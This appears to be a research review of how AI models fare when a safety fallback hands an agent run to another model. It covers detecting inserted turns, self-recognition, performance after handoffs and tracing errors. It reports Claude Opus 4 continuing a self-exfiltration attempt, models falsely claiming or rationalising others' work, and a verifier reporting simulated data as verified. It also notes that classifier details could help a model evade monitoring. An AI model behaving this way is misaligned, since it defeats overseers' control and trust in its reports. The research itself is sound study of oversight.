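Anthropic's fallback block seems to be meant for software. When an answer is blocked mid-stream, the API passes only the text of the partial answer to the receiving model, so the model probably doesn't see the fallback block at that point. The orchestrator sends the fallback block back with the next call, but it is unclear whether the receiving model ever sees any trace of it.

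An orchestrator can add its own notice of the handoff. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) moved coding tasks from one model to another in several ways. If the receiving model got the full trajectory, it got no notice of the change. If it got a summary or no trajectory, it also got a short message mentioning "a previous agent" whose file changes were still in place, but the message did not name the previous model.

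Their full trajectories also included the sending model's reasoning, which a fallback on Anthropic's API usually drops. After such a fallback, the receiving model has less evidence about which model took the earlier steps and why.

A model that isn't told about a handoff would have to infer it. Researchers have tested three abilities that might help: recognising its own writing, noticing that someone inserted or altered an earlier turn, and naming which model it is. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

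### Recognising one's own writing

*AwarenessBench* (2026) describes self-recognition as attributing text by its statistical patterns, without remembering writing it. Its test pairs a model's continuation of a short text with the original human continuation, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Telling a model from a person is probably easier than telling two related models apart.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing, using texts from ten models. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90 percent of the time, and most models scored below that. Most of the models rarely claimed any text as their own. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

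Models may still react to their own writing without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain five open-weight models were about each next word while reading answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In a wider comparison, the effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The paper did not test agent runs. If the effect also occurs there, a receiving model would be less certain when continuing another model's work than its own, but a user would see no direct sign of this.

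Anthropic's fallbacks stay within the Claude family, which makes a handoff harder for the receiving model to recognise. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), models identified text from their own family with high accuracy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the exact version of a model only 0 to 26 percent of the time. A receiving Claude model might therefore correctly recognise the earlier steps as Claude's but miss that a different Claude model took them.

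### Noticing an inserted turn

To the receiving model, an unannounced handoff is much like a very long prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefills. They used everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and asked the model whether all its earlier content was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never flagged an untouched conversation.

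The rate was lowest, at 9 percent, for a complete earlier turn, which is also the closest match to a handoff. When Opus 4.5 could reason first or had a description of what to look for, its balanced accuracy on complete turns rose from near chance to about 70 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on genuine and foreign text, so guessing gives 50 percent.

In 28 percent of the trials with a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still answered that it had written everything. A receiving model might likewise abandon the sending model's plan without telling the user.

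Wang and colleagues also used agent trajectories from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Six models each worked on 50 tasks, and then each model had to say whether it had produced a given trajectory. The balanced accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question:

| Model asked | Doesn't mention insertion | Mentions possible insertion | Describes insertion and its signs | Mentions insertion and asks for reasoning |
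|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 54.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

The high scores for the Claude models are less relevant to safety fallback than they look. When testing a Claude model, the researchers left out trajectories by other Claude models because the sources would have been nearly identical. The table therefore doesn't cover handoffs such as Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, which are probably harder.

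Some of the answers also depended on clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if the repair had succeeded. After a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." In another test, Opus 4.5 correctly disowned a message because of a hidden formatting tag that the test software had left in it.

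Models very rarely mention tampering unless asked. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and told 14 models only to continue. Each model wrote 2,772 continuations, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned tampering. But when asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). A handoff offers less contrast than this test, because at first all the earlier turns come from the sending model.

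Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, suggest how models make these judgements. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for the word to the model's activity from before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. It seems to have compared the word with what it had been about to say.

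G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food, the model could report that someone had started its answer with "Haggis is". Its reports changed when the researchers replaced the stored internal activity for the user's prompt, even after the answer was complete.

A receiving model has to form such expectations from the trajectory, because it cannot inherit the sending model's internal activity. A step it would have taken itself gives it no sign of a handoff, so it is likely to miss a handoff between similar models, at least until it reaches a step it would not have taken. This is an inference, since neither study tested handoffs. Lindsey also calls the introspective abilities highly unreliable.

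### Naming which model one is

A model that can't tell who took the earlier steps may still identify its own model family correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, gave a wrong one in four and refused to answer in two. None gave its exact model name. The study's non-reasoning models were much less clear about their identity.

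Prompts designed to confuse models about their identity can make them get even their developer wrong. When *STEMMA* (2026) used such prompts, the models that claimed another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model that correctly calls itself Claude doesn't reveal whether one Claude model has replaced another. A more specific name may be wrong. If an orchestrator's standing instructions include "You are Claude Fable 5.1", the API sends the same instructions to Opus 4.8 after a fallback, and Opus 4.8 may well repeat the name. A user who needs to know which model is acting should check the response fields instead of asking the model. Even a model that correctly calls itself Opus 4.8 may not know which model took an earlier step in the run.

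### When the editor shows one mode and the model follows another

A model can also be wrong about its working mode when no other model is involved. The code editor Cursor has an Ask mode for questions and an Agent mode in which the model edits files. In the forum thread *Switching Between Modes*, Cursor acknowledged that switching modes within a chat can trigger a fault in which the interface shows one mode while the model receives instructions for the other. A user who has selected Agent mode may then get an explanation of a change instead of the change.

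In this case, the user can read the display correctly and still be wrong about how the model will behave. The display fails the test for mode awareness because it shows "Agent" whether or not the model has the right instructions.

Cursor recommended starting a new chat or telling the model, "You are in Agent mode. Edit the files directly." It said the message usually works but gave no figures. The reported success of such a short message suggests that a model's understanding of its own situation depends heavily on the text it receives. An orchestrator could probably correct a receiving model's understanding of the run in the same way, but a false statement in the trajectory could also mislead the model.

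### Explaining steps that another model took

Suppose that after the date function is repaired, the programmer asks why the agent opened the file of test inputs. Fable 5.1 opened it, and Opus 4.8 never received Fable 5.1's reasoning. Opus 4.8 can read the trajectory and suggest a plausible reason, such as checking which input had failed. It may be right, but it is reconstructing another model's reasons, even if its answer begins "I opened the file because".

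No study appears to have tested explanations after a real handoff, so this is an inference from what the receiving model gets. Related experiments make it more plausible. In one, Lindsey's intervention led Opus 4.1 to accept a forced word as its own, and the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined how models explain their answers after researchers insert text into their reasoning. One inserted passage gave a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer about the twentieth century. Without the insertion, he appeared in about 99 percent of answers. The paper gives the claim that Einstein did most of his work before the twentieth century as an example of a fabricated explanation.

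A model can also misreport its reasons for steps it took itself. But if one model does the whole run, its earlier reasoning may still be in the trajectory for it to consult. A fallback usually removes that reasoning. Users could instead ask which test result or file supports a step, because they can check the answer against the trajectory.

An orchestrator could also tell the sending model to write its reasons in its visible messages, which do survive a fallback. Anthropic warns that asking a model to reproduce its reasoning verbatim or in full can cause a block for which there is no recommended fallback model. It suggests that developers instead ask the model to explain its answer briefly, give its evidence or summarise what it did.

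### Should the orchestrator tell the receiving model?

The main argument for telling the receiving model about the handoff is that it might then check the earlier work more carefully. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khullar and colleagues, which found that models judge actions more favourably when the context presents those actions as their own. Wang and colleagues also cite the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in which Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic called this "a form of over-deference" to a past instance of the model. A receiving model that knows the earlier steps are not its own may abandon a bad plan more readily.

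The closest direct evidence comes from a warning that Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 before some of their preference tests. They told the model that someone might have inserted assistant content, and that it should continue as normal if the content sounded like its own. With the warning, the model detected text that argued against its preference 24 to 28 percentage points more often, and resisted such text 17 to 45 points more often. But in the tests with a complete earlier turn, it also mistakenly moved away from its own untouched answer 12 percent of the time, up from 1 percent without the warning.

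In an agent run, a similar overreaction could lead the receiving model to repeat tests or undo correct edits. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because the warning described an attack and the experiments were about preferences. A plain statement that another model took the first eight steps might cause less suspicion, and it would be more accurate than the warning because the orchestrator can identify exactly where the handoff occurred.

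A notice that names the classifier and its category reveals something about how the developer monitors the model. Wang and colleagues raise the concern that a model could use such information to evade safety measures. Learning that its predecessor triggered a cybersecurity block might also make the receiving model too cautious about the remaining harmless work, although nobody seems to have measured this. A notice with only the model name and the step number would probably be enough for re-checking.

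The experiments by Ganz and colleagues can't settle the question because the runs that mentioned a previous agent also removed or summarised the trajectory, so any difference in the results could come from either change. A better-controlled experiment would give the receiving model the same trajectory with and without one sentence about the handoff, then count the errors it corrects and the correct work it undoes. It would also include the sentence in some runs without a handoff, to show how much of the effect comes from the suggestion alone.

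## How well one model continues another model's work

A receiving model can do well without knowing about the handoff if the earlier steps give it a good start. In 2026, several research teams replaced the model partway through a task and compared the results with what each model achieved alone. In most of these experiments, models did better than they did alone after taking over from a stronger model and worse after taking over from a weaker one. Safety fallback usually hands the work to a weaker model, which therefore tends to benefit from the earlier steps but still falls short of the requested model.

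### Switching models during a coding task

Ganz and colleagues ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model in each pair is stronger and more expensive. They tested handoffs in both directions within each pair.

Each handoff came at one of seven points. Runs differ in length, so the researchers defined these points as percentiles, from the 5th to the 50th, of the number of steps the starting model takes on tasks of similar difficulty. On medium-difficulty tasks, for example, Opus 4.7 handed over after 8 steps at the earliest point and 23 at the latest.

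The files that the sending model had edited always stayed in place. The researchers varied what else the receiving model got:

- The full trajectory.
- A summary written by the sending model.
- A summary that the receiving model wrote itself and then worked from.
- No trajectory, only the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it.

Two handoff directions, seven handoff points and four ways of passing on the record make 56 combinations for each pair of models. Each model also did every task alone, bringing the total for both pairs to 58,000 runs.

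To compare the results, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the stronger model's advantage remained after a handoff:

```
quality recovery = 100 × (R_handoff − R_weaker) / (R_stronger − R_weaker)
```

R is the percentage of tasks solved. A score of 0 means the run did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger model alone. Some runs end before the planned handoff, so the calculation includes only tasks on which the handoff took place. The two models' solo results cover the same tasks.

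Haiku 4.5 alone solved 54.6 percent of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 alone solved 75.8 percent. When Opus passed its full trajectory to Haiku, the runs solved 65.6 percent. The quality recovery, which is the share of the gap between the two models that the handoff closed, is therefore 11.0 / 21.2, or about 52 percent.

The paper gives 50 percent because it calculates the recovery at each handoff point and then averages the seven results. The calculation above averages the solved rates first, which gives more weight to handoffs where the two models' rates were further apart. The gap averaged 17.8 percentage points at the three earliest handoffs and 23.8 at the four later ones. Recovery was also higher at the later handoffs, so the extra weight raises the result slightly.

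The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the paper's figure for quality recovery in parentheses:

| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full trajectory | Sending model's summary | Receiving model's summary | No trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 (50) | 66.8 (56) | 63.7 (42) | 60.9 (28) |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 (79) | 79.8 (72) | 80.4 (75) | 75.4 (53) |
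| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 (47) | 71.8 (60) | 69.6 (49) | 72.4 (64) |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 (36) | 68.8 (40) | 68.8 (40) | 79.7 (84) |

When given the full trajectory, the weaker models kept at least half of the stronger model's advantage. Performance fell by about 10 points in the Claude pair and 5 in the GPT pair compared with leaving the stronger model in place. When the stronger models, Opus and Sol, took over instead, each recovered less than half of the gap, even though they did all the remaining work.

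### Keeping or dropping the earlier record

Removing the previous model's trajectory helped when Sol took over from Luna and when Opus took over from Haiku, but it hurt when those handoffs were reversed. Sol's solve rate was 12.2 points higher without Luna's trajectory (95 percent confidence interval, 9.2 to 15.4), and Opus's was 3.1 points higher without Haiku's (1.3 to 5.0). Haiku's solve rate was 4.7 points lower without Opus's trajectory (2.1 to 7.3), and Luna's was 5.6 points lower without Sol's.

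A plausible explanation is that a strong model follows a weaker model's mistaken approach, whereas a weak model benefits from a diagnosis it could not have made itself. The step counts after the handoff fit the explanation for weak models. Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps without the trajectory as with the sending model's summary, and Luna took 2.0 times as many, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had found.

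Opus and Sol recovered less when they took over later and had more of the weaker model's work to deal with. Haiku recovered more after later handoffs, 61 percent compared with 35 percent after early ones. The timing of the handoff made little difference for Luna.

Ganz and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether telling the receiving model about the swap helps. They gave Opus the full trajectory from Haiku and added one message saying that the previous agent had used a different model. Opus solved 70.5 percent of the tasks with the message and 69.3 percent without it. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference and doesn't count the errors Opus corrected or the correct edits it undid. A notice therefore seems to help a strong receiving model only a little, if at all. The researchers did not test this with a weaker receiving model.

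### Tasks that reveal information gradually

An agent working on SWE-bench has the complete request from the start, but Ganz and colleagues also tested handoffs on 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. The receiving model always got the full conversation. On these tasks, Opus recovered 86 percent of the gap after taking over from Haiku, but Haiku recovered only 31 percent after taking over from Opus.

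The ranking reversed because the last requirement always arrived after the handoff. For example, a user might ask for a function that sorts names, then add that it must ignore titles such as "Dr", and finally that it must handle names without a surname. Only the receiving model sees all three requirements, so its ability matters most. A fallback to a weaker model may therefore do more damage in a run where the user keeps adding instructions than in one that starts with a full description.

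The GPT pair's results were less regular. When Luna took over programming tasks from Sol halfway through or later, it did about as well as Sol alone. On tasks that required turning a table into a sentence, it did no better than Luna alone unless the handoff came just before the last message.

The team's third setting was web search, with 200 difficult questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. Sol recovered 96 percent of the gap after taking over from Luna, and Luna recovered 57 percent after taking over from Sol. Luna's record probably did Sol so little harm because much of it was web pages, which are equally useful whichever model found them. These figures are rougher than the coding figures because they come from fewer tasks and only two handoff points.

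### Switching for only the last answer

A handoff can affect even a single answer. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all of a conversation except the last answer, which another model wrote. They tested every combination of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

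Their switch effect compares the receiving model with itself:

```
Δ(A→B) = average over all conversations e of [ s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e) ]
```

Here s(A→B, e) is the score when model A writes the earlier answers in conversation e and model B writes the last one. In s(B→B, e), model B writes all the answers. A negative effect means B did worse after A's answers than after its own.

CoQA consists of conversations with questions about a short passage, and its score measures how many words the last answer shares with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions that software can check, such as a required word or a maximum length. A conversation succeeds only if it meets every instruction.

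Of the 72 combinations with two different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. At the researchers' 95 percent level, chance alone would produce about 3.6 significant effects on each benchmark (5 percent of 72). The excess is too large to dismiss, but the 72 results are not independent. All eight handoffs to a given model share the same baseline, so if that model happened to do badly in its solo run, all eight would look better than they should.

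On CoQA, the effects ranged from −4.5 points, when DeepSeek-V3.2 took over from GPT-5 nano, to +4.2 points, when GPT-5 nano took over from Gemini 3 Flash. On Multi-IF, they ranged from −7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, to +13.1 points, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Multi-IF score also counts the sending model's turns. GPT-5 nano succeeded in 33.3 percent of conversations alone and in 46.5 percent after Sonnet, the same rate as Sonnet alone. Some of that improvement may come from Sonnet following the early instructions better, rather than from a change in how GPT-5 nano wrote the last answer.

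The CoQA result avoids this problem, since only the last answer counts. It is also more surprising, because the receiving model could have checked the passage, which was still in the conversation. Khraishi and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled. Suppose the passage says that a girl got a ring from her brother, but the sending model answered "her uncle". If the next question is "Where does he live?", the receiving model may look up the uncle's home without checking who gave her the ring. In an agent run, the receiving model could likewise accept a wrong conclusion about the cause of an error, even if the file that disproves it is still in the trajectory.

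Most of the variation between combinations follows a simple pattern:

```
Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε(A,B)
```

The effect of a handoff from model A to model B is the sum of four terms. The average effect is μ. Prefix influence, α(A), measures how much A's earlier answers tend to help or harm whichever model comes next. Suffix susceptibility, β(B), measures how B tends to react to answers it did not write. The remainder, ε(A,B), is specific to the pair. When Haiku 4.5 takes over from GPT-5 nano on Multi-IF, the first three terms predict a loss of 4.6 points. The observed loss is 7.6 points, so the other 3.0 points are specific to that pair.

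This formula explained 70 percent of the variation on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF in a test that predicted each combination from the others. Prefix influence was moderately consistent across the two benchmarks (correlation about 0.6), but suffix susceptibility was not (about 0.2). A fallback model that handles other models' conversations well on one kind of task therefore may not do so on another.

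Of the 72 combinations, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 is the most similar to Anthropic's fallbacks. Its effects were +2.4 points on CoQA and +1.5 on Multi-IF, neither significant. The baseline is also Haiku, so these figures don't include the loss from no longer having Sonnet.

### What the receiving model has to find out again

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort of taking over a task as well as the result. They had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 SWE-bench tasks and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit to the program, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run had a failed test, so this gave 181 handoff points. Qwen, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 each continued from every point with each of four records, for a total of 2,172 runs.

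All the receiving models got the task and the files as Qwen had left them. Some got nothing else, while others also got Qwen's full log, a prose summary, or notes with fixed headings. In the notes, software filled in facts such as the changed files, the last test command, and its result. Qwen filled in other fields, including its understanding of the problem, remaining doubts, changes that might need undoing, and a recommended next step.

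The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning model actions and tool results, after the handoff:

| Receiving model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
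| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every kind of record saved effort, but the medians slightly overstate the savings. When KC and Budathoki compared runs from the same handoff point, Gemma used only 1 to 18 percent fewer events with structured notes than with the files alone. The effort figures also leave out the effort of writing the summaries and notes.

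The full log significantly increased the solved rate for all three models, while summaries and structured notes did so only for Devstral. The log's drawback is a longer first prompt, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for summaries or structured notes. The models still processed less text in total with the log because they needed fewer steps afterwards.

At 61 of the 181 handoff points, Qwen had already solved the task, and the receiving model only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral kept 77 percent of these solutions intact when it had only the files and 95 percent when it had the full log. A receiving model can thus break working code by trying to repair it, and a record of the earlier tests helps prevent this. At the 110 points where the work was simply unfinished, the models solved 14 to 24 percent of the tasks from the files alone and 24 to 28 percent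 with the type of record that worked best for each model.

The best kind of record varied from case to case. In one repair of the documentation tool Sphinx, only the run with the full log succeeded. In another Sphinx repair, only the run with structured notes succeeded, and those notes included the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about Qwen's partial fix. The run with structured notes failed in a repair of the testing tool pytest, where the notes didn't make clear whether Qwen's change had passed its tests. Chance may explain some of these differences, since each result comes from a single run, but the pytest case shows why handoff notes should include the exact test result.

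### When a full record helps

Sol solved more tasks without Luna's trajectory, while all three models in *Handoff Debt* solved more with Qwen's log. Differences in model strength explain most of this apparent conflict. KC and Budathoki's models all had between 24 and 31 billion parameters, and in a third of the runs Qwen was continuing its own work. None of their runs went from a clearly weaker model to a clearly stronger one. Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from Qwen's log, which matches what Ganz and colleagues found for weaker receiving models.

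How the record was presented may explain some of the remaining difference. KC and Budathoki labelled the log as another agent's history and told the receiving model to check important claims against the files. In their main experiment, Ganz and colleagues provided the full trajectory without any such warning. Their brief notice that the model had changed helped Opus by only about a point, but an instruction to verify the earlier work might help more.

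Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *New Model, Old Habits* that model strength affects results after a handoff. They tested series of linked tasks, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, and changed the model between tasks. After taking over from Qwen3.5-27B, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B completed 28.6 percent of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7 percent with summaries, while it averaged about 12 percent alone. When the 27B model took over from the 4B model, it completed 23.7 percent with the full record and 29.9 percent with summaries, compared with about 43 percent alone.

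Part of the reason is that models copy working habits from the record, whether good or bad. In the shopping tasks, the 4B model normally used about 3.8 words per search and the 27B model about 8.2. After a handoff with the full record, the 4B model used about 7.9 words and the 27B model about 4.5, so each came close to the other's normal search length.

Earlier mistakes, such as a wrong purchase, also contribute. To separate their effect from that of copied habits, Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where the sending model had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks as the receiving model would have alone. In shopping, this reduced the 27B model's loss after taking over from the 4B model from 33.4 to 14.5 points. The remaining loss is consistent with copied habits but doesn't prove that they caused it, because two records with the same successes can still contain different information.

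### Restarting instead of continuing

If a weaker model's record gets in the way, a stronger model might do better to start again. In the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues calculated that restarting with Opus would solve 79.2 percent of the tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of Haiku's discarded steps. Continuing from Haiku's full trajectory solved 69.2 percent at $1.61. In the GPT pair, a restart would also solve more tasks (83.7 against 67.5 percent) but would cost more ($0.51 against $0.36). The researchers combined existing solo runs to get the restart figures, which therefore don't account for actions outside the agent's working copy that a restart can't undo, such as sending an email.

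*SWE-Router* (2026) builds a similar choice into an orchestrator, which reads a weaker model's partial run before deciding which model should do the task. If the orchestrator picks the stronger model, that model starts from scratch.

The middle option, keeping the edited files but dropping the record, worked best for Sol and Opus. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a related method when a model restarts its own failing run. The new attempt gets the earlier edits but no prose summary, because long summaries made the agent stick to the reasoning that had failed.

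A strong model can also abandon an earlier model's approach when it knows the earlier attempts failed. In *LEASH* (2026), the orchestrator tells a strong agent that a weaker one made the earlier attempts and did not finish. In one example, the weaker agent spent 23 steps browsing for a LibreOffice extension without installing it. The strong agent switched to the command line and installed it. The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they show that a change of approach is possible but not how often it happens.

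It is hard to choose when to restart a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated that restarting at the best point would raise an agent's expected success from 44 to 57 percent. But restarting where language models judged the run had gone wrong did not help, and in most cases it made results slightly worse. The judges often placed the restart too late in failed runs or restarted runs that would have succeeded. The 57 percent estimate assumes that the orchestrator never restarts a run that is going to succeed, which it could not know in practice.

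After a safety fallback, a restart looks less attractive. Restarting with the weaker fallback model loses the stronger model's work, which is usually worth keeping, and restarting with the requested model will probably trigger the classifier again as soon as the model reads the same file. A restart makes most sense when the agent can do the task without that file.

### From planned switches to safety fallback

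The results for handoffs to weaker models suggest that a run with a safety fallback will usually perform between the two models' normal levels. They also suggest that the fallback model should get as much of the earlier record as possible. But all these experiments switched models at a chosen step, event or turn, whereas a classifier triggers the switch based on what the agent has just read or written.

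That difference affects which runs switch. An agent that triggers a cybersecurity classifier may be working on a subject where the two models differ more than usual, or it may have opened a harmless file that contains a few alarming words. The 5 to 10 points lost in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues therefore can't be used as a forecast. The rough estimate from Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials was about 18 points, but it involved other models and tasks. None of the experiments switched models mid-sentence, which a streamed fallback can do.

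Another difference is that Anthropic's fallbacks usually drop the sending model's reasoning. Choi and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the reasoning while keeping the actions, results and final answers. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, its success rate fell from 28.6 to 12.5 percent without the reasoning, about what it achieved alone. When it took over from a DeepSeek model, its success rate fell from 28.2 to 15.1 percent.

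This result is worrying for safety fallback because removing the reasoning from a stronger model's record eliminated most of the record's benefit. The loss was much smaller between models of similar size. When Gemma 4 31B took over from Qwen3.5-27B, removing the reasoning lowered success in travel planning by about 4 points and raised it slightly in shopping and web search. Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 are probably closer in ability than a 27B and a 4B model, so the loss may be moderate, but nobody seems to have measured it for a real fallback pair.

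Summaries and structured notes written before the block could replace some of the lost reasoning. The requested model can't write a summary once it is blocked, so it would have to add short notes to its visible messages every few steps, or software would have to record the changed files and latest test results. Asking the fallback model to summarise the trajectory is easier to arrange but less promising. Haiku did slightly worse with its own summary of Opus's work than with the full trajectory, although the difference could be due to chance.

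When a run returns from the fallback model to the requested model, it moves from a weaker model to a stronger one, so the advice about the record changes. Choi and colleagues tested runs that switched back and forth three times. Before each return to the stronger model, their method summarised the weaker model's work and left the stronger model's own record intact. This method did better than passing on the full record in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. It would be hard to use in an orchestrator that relies on Anthropic's sticky routing, because the orchestrator has no advance notice of when the API will try the requested model again.

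Developers who choose their own fallback models can at least test them beforehand. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying saved conversations through a candidate model to see how well it continues them. For safety fallback, the most useful test would start from trajectories that a classifier has flagged.

Ganz, Khraishi, KC and their co-authors all measured the quality of the work, but not whether the receiving model behaved safely. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on behaviour. It studied agents that gradually depart from the goal in their standing instructions. In a simulated investment fund, the agent had to maximise profit while messages urged it to favour the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal under this pressure over 30 steps. The newer models kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start.

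The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to depart from the goal, as GPT-4o mini had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the versions of the fund experiment. Most of the models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where the decisions were simpler.

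Menon and colleagues tested handoffs from a weaker model that had already gone wrong. In a safety fallback, a weaker model typically continues from the record of a stronger one, which may have done nothing wrong. The fallback model might also copy good conduct, such as asking before deleting files, as Qwen3.5-4B copied longer searches, but none of these experiments tested that.

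## Tracing an error to the model that made it

When a run with a handoff fails, the model acting at the end may not have made the original mistake. An investigator has to find the step where the error began, which may be many steps before the visible failure, and then look up which model produced that step. But the log may contain only one model name for the whole run.

### How an early mistake spreads

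*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes error propagation as adoption. One agent makes a false statement, and other agents read it and repeat it in their own outputs. The same can happen in a single agent loop, because the model at each step reads the steps before it. If the model wrongly writes at step 3 that a server uses port 8080, it may put that number in a settings file at step 10, and the connection may not fail until step 40.

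*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a published run in which the visible failure came after the mistakes that caused it. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. The failure was visible in the remaining 81 turns, when the agent kept reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

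The researchers then examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and noted the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the Who&When benchmark, that mistake came a median of 18 percent of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, about two thirds of the run's length, since most of these runs were short.

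In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents retried or made a new plan, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

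The main weakness of this study is that a language model, Claude, made the annotations and no person checked a sample of them. The 88 Who&When runs do have human labels, and Claude chose the same step as the human annotators in 40 of them, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier choice isn't necessarily a disagreement, because the human annotators were looking for the decisive step and Claude for the first step that led to it.

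How early errors start varies between systems. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divided research agents' runs into thirds. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that set off later ones came in the first third. An open-source agent had fewer such early errors and made more than 40 percent of its errors in the last third.

None of these studies involved a safety fallback, but the timing of mistakes and failures matters when a fallback switches models. If a handoff came halfway through runs like those from Who&When, the sending model would have made at least half of the original mistakes, but the failure would usually appear after the receiving model took over. Anyone who judged by the visible failure would often blame the wrong model.

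Errors can also decrease as an answer passes from one model to another. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains across ten subjects in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B answered in turn, each reading the earlier answers and producing an updated one. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models removed some correct material or added new mistakes. Each model rewrote the whole answer, so it could reconsider every claim. A receiving model in an agent run usually builds on earlier claims without restating them, so it will probably correct fewer.

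### Which datasets mix different models

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known classification of such failures, which has 14 types in three groups. Across 1,642 recorded runs, about 44 percent of the failures concerned the system's design, such as agents disobeying the task or repeating steps. About 32 percent were misalignment between agents, such as not asking for clarification, and about 24 percent concerned checking results.

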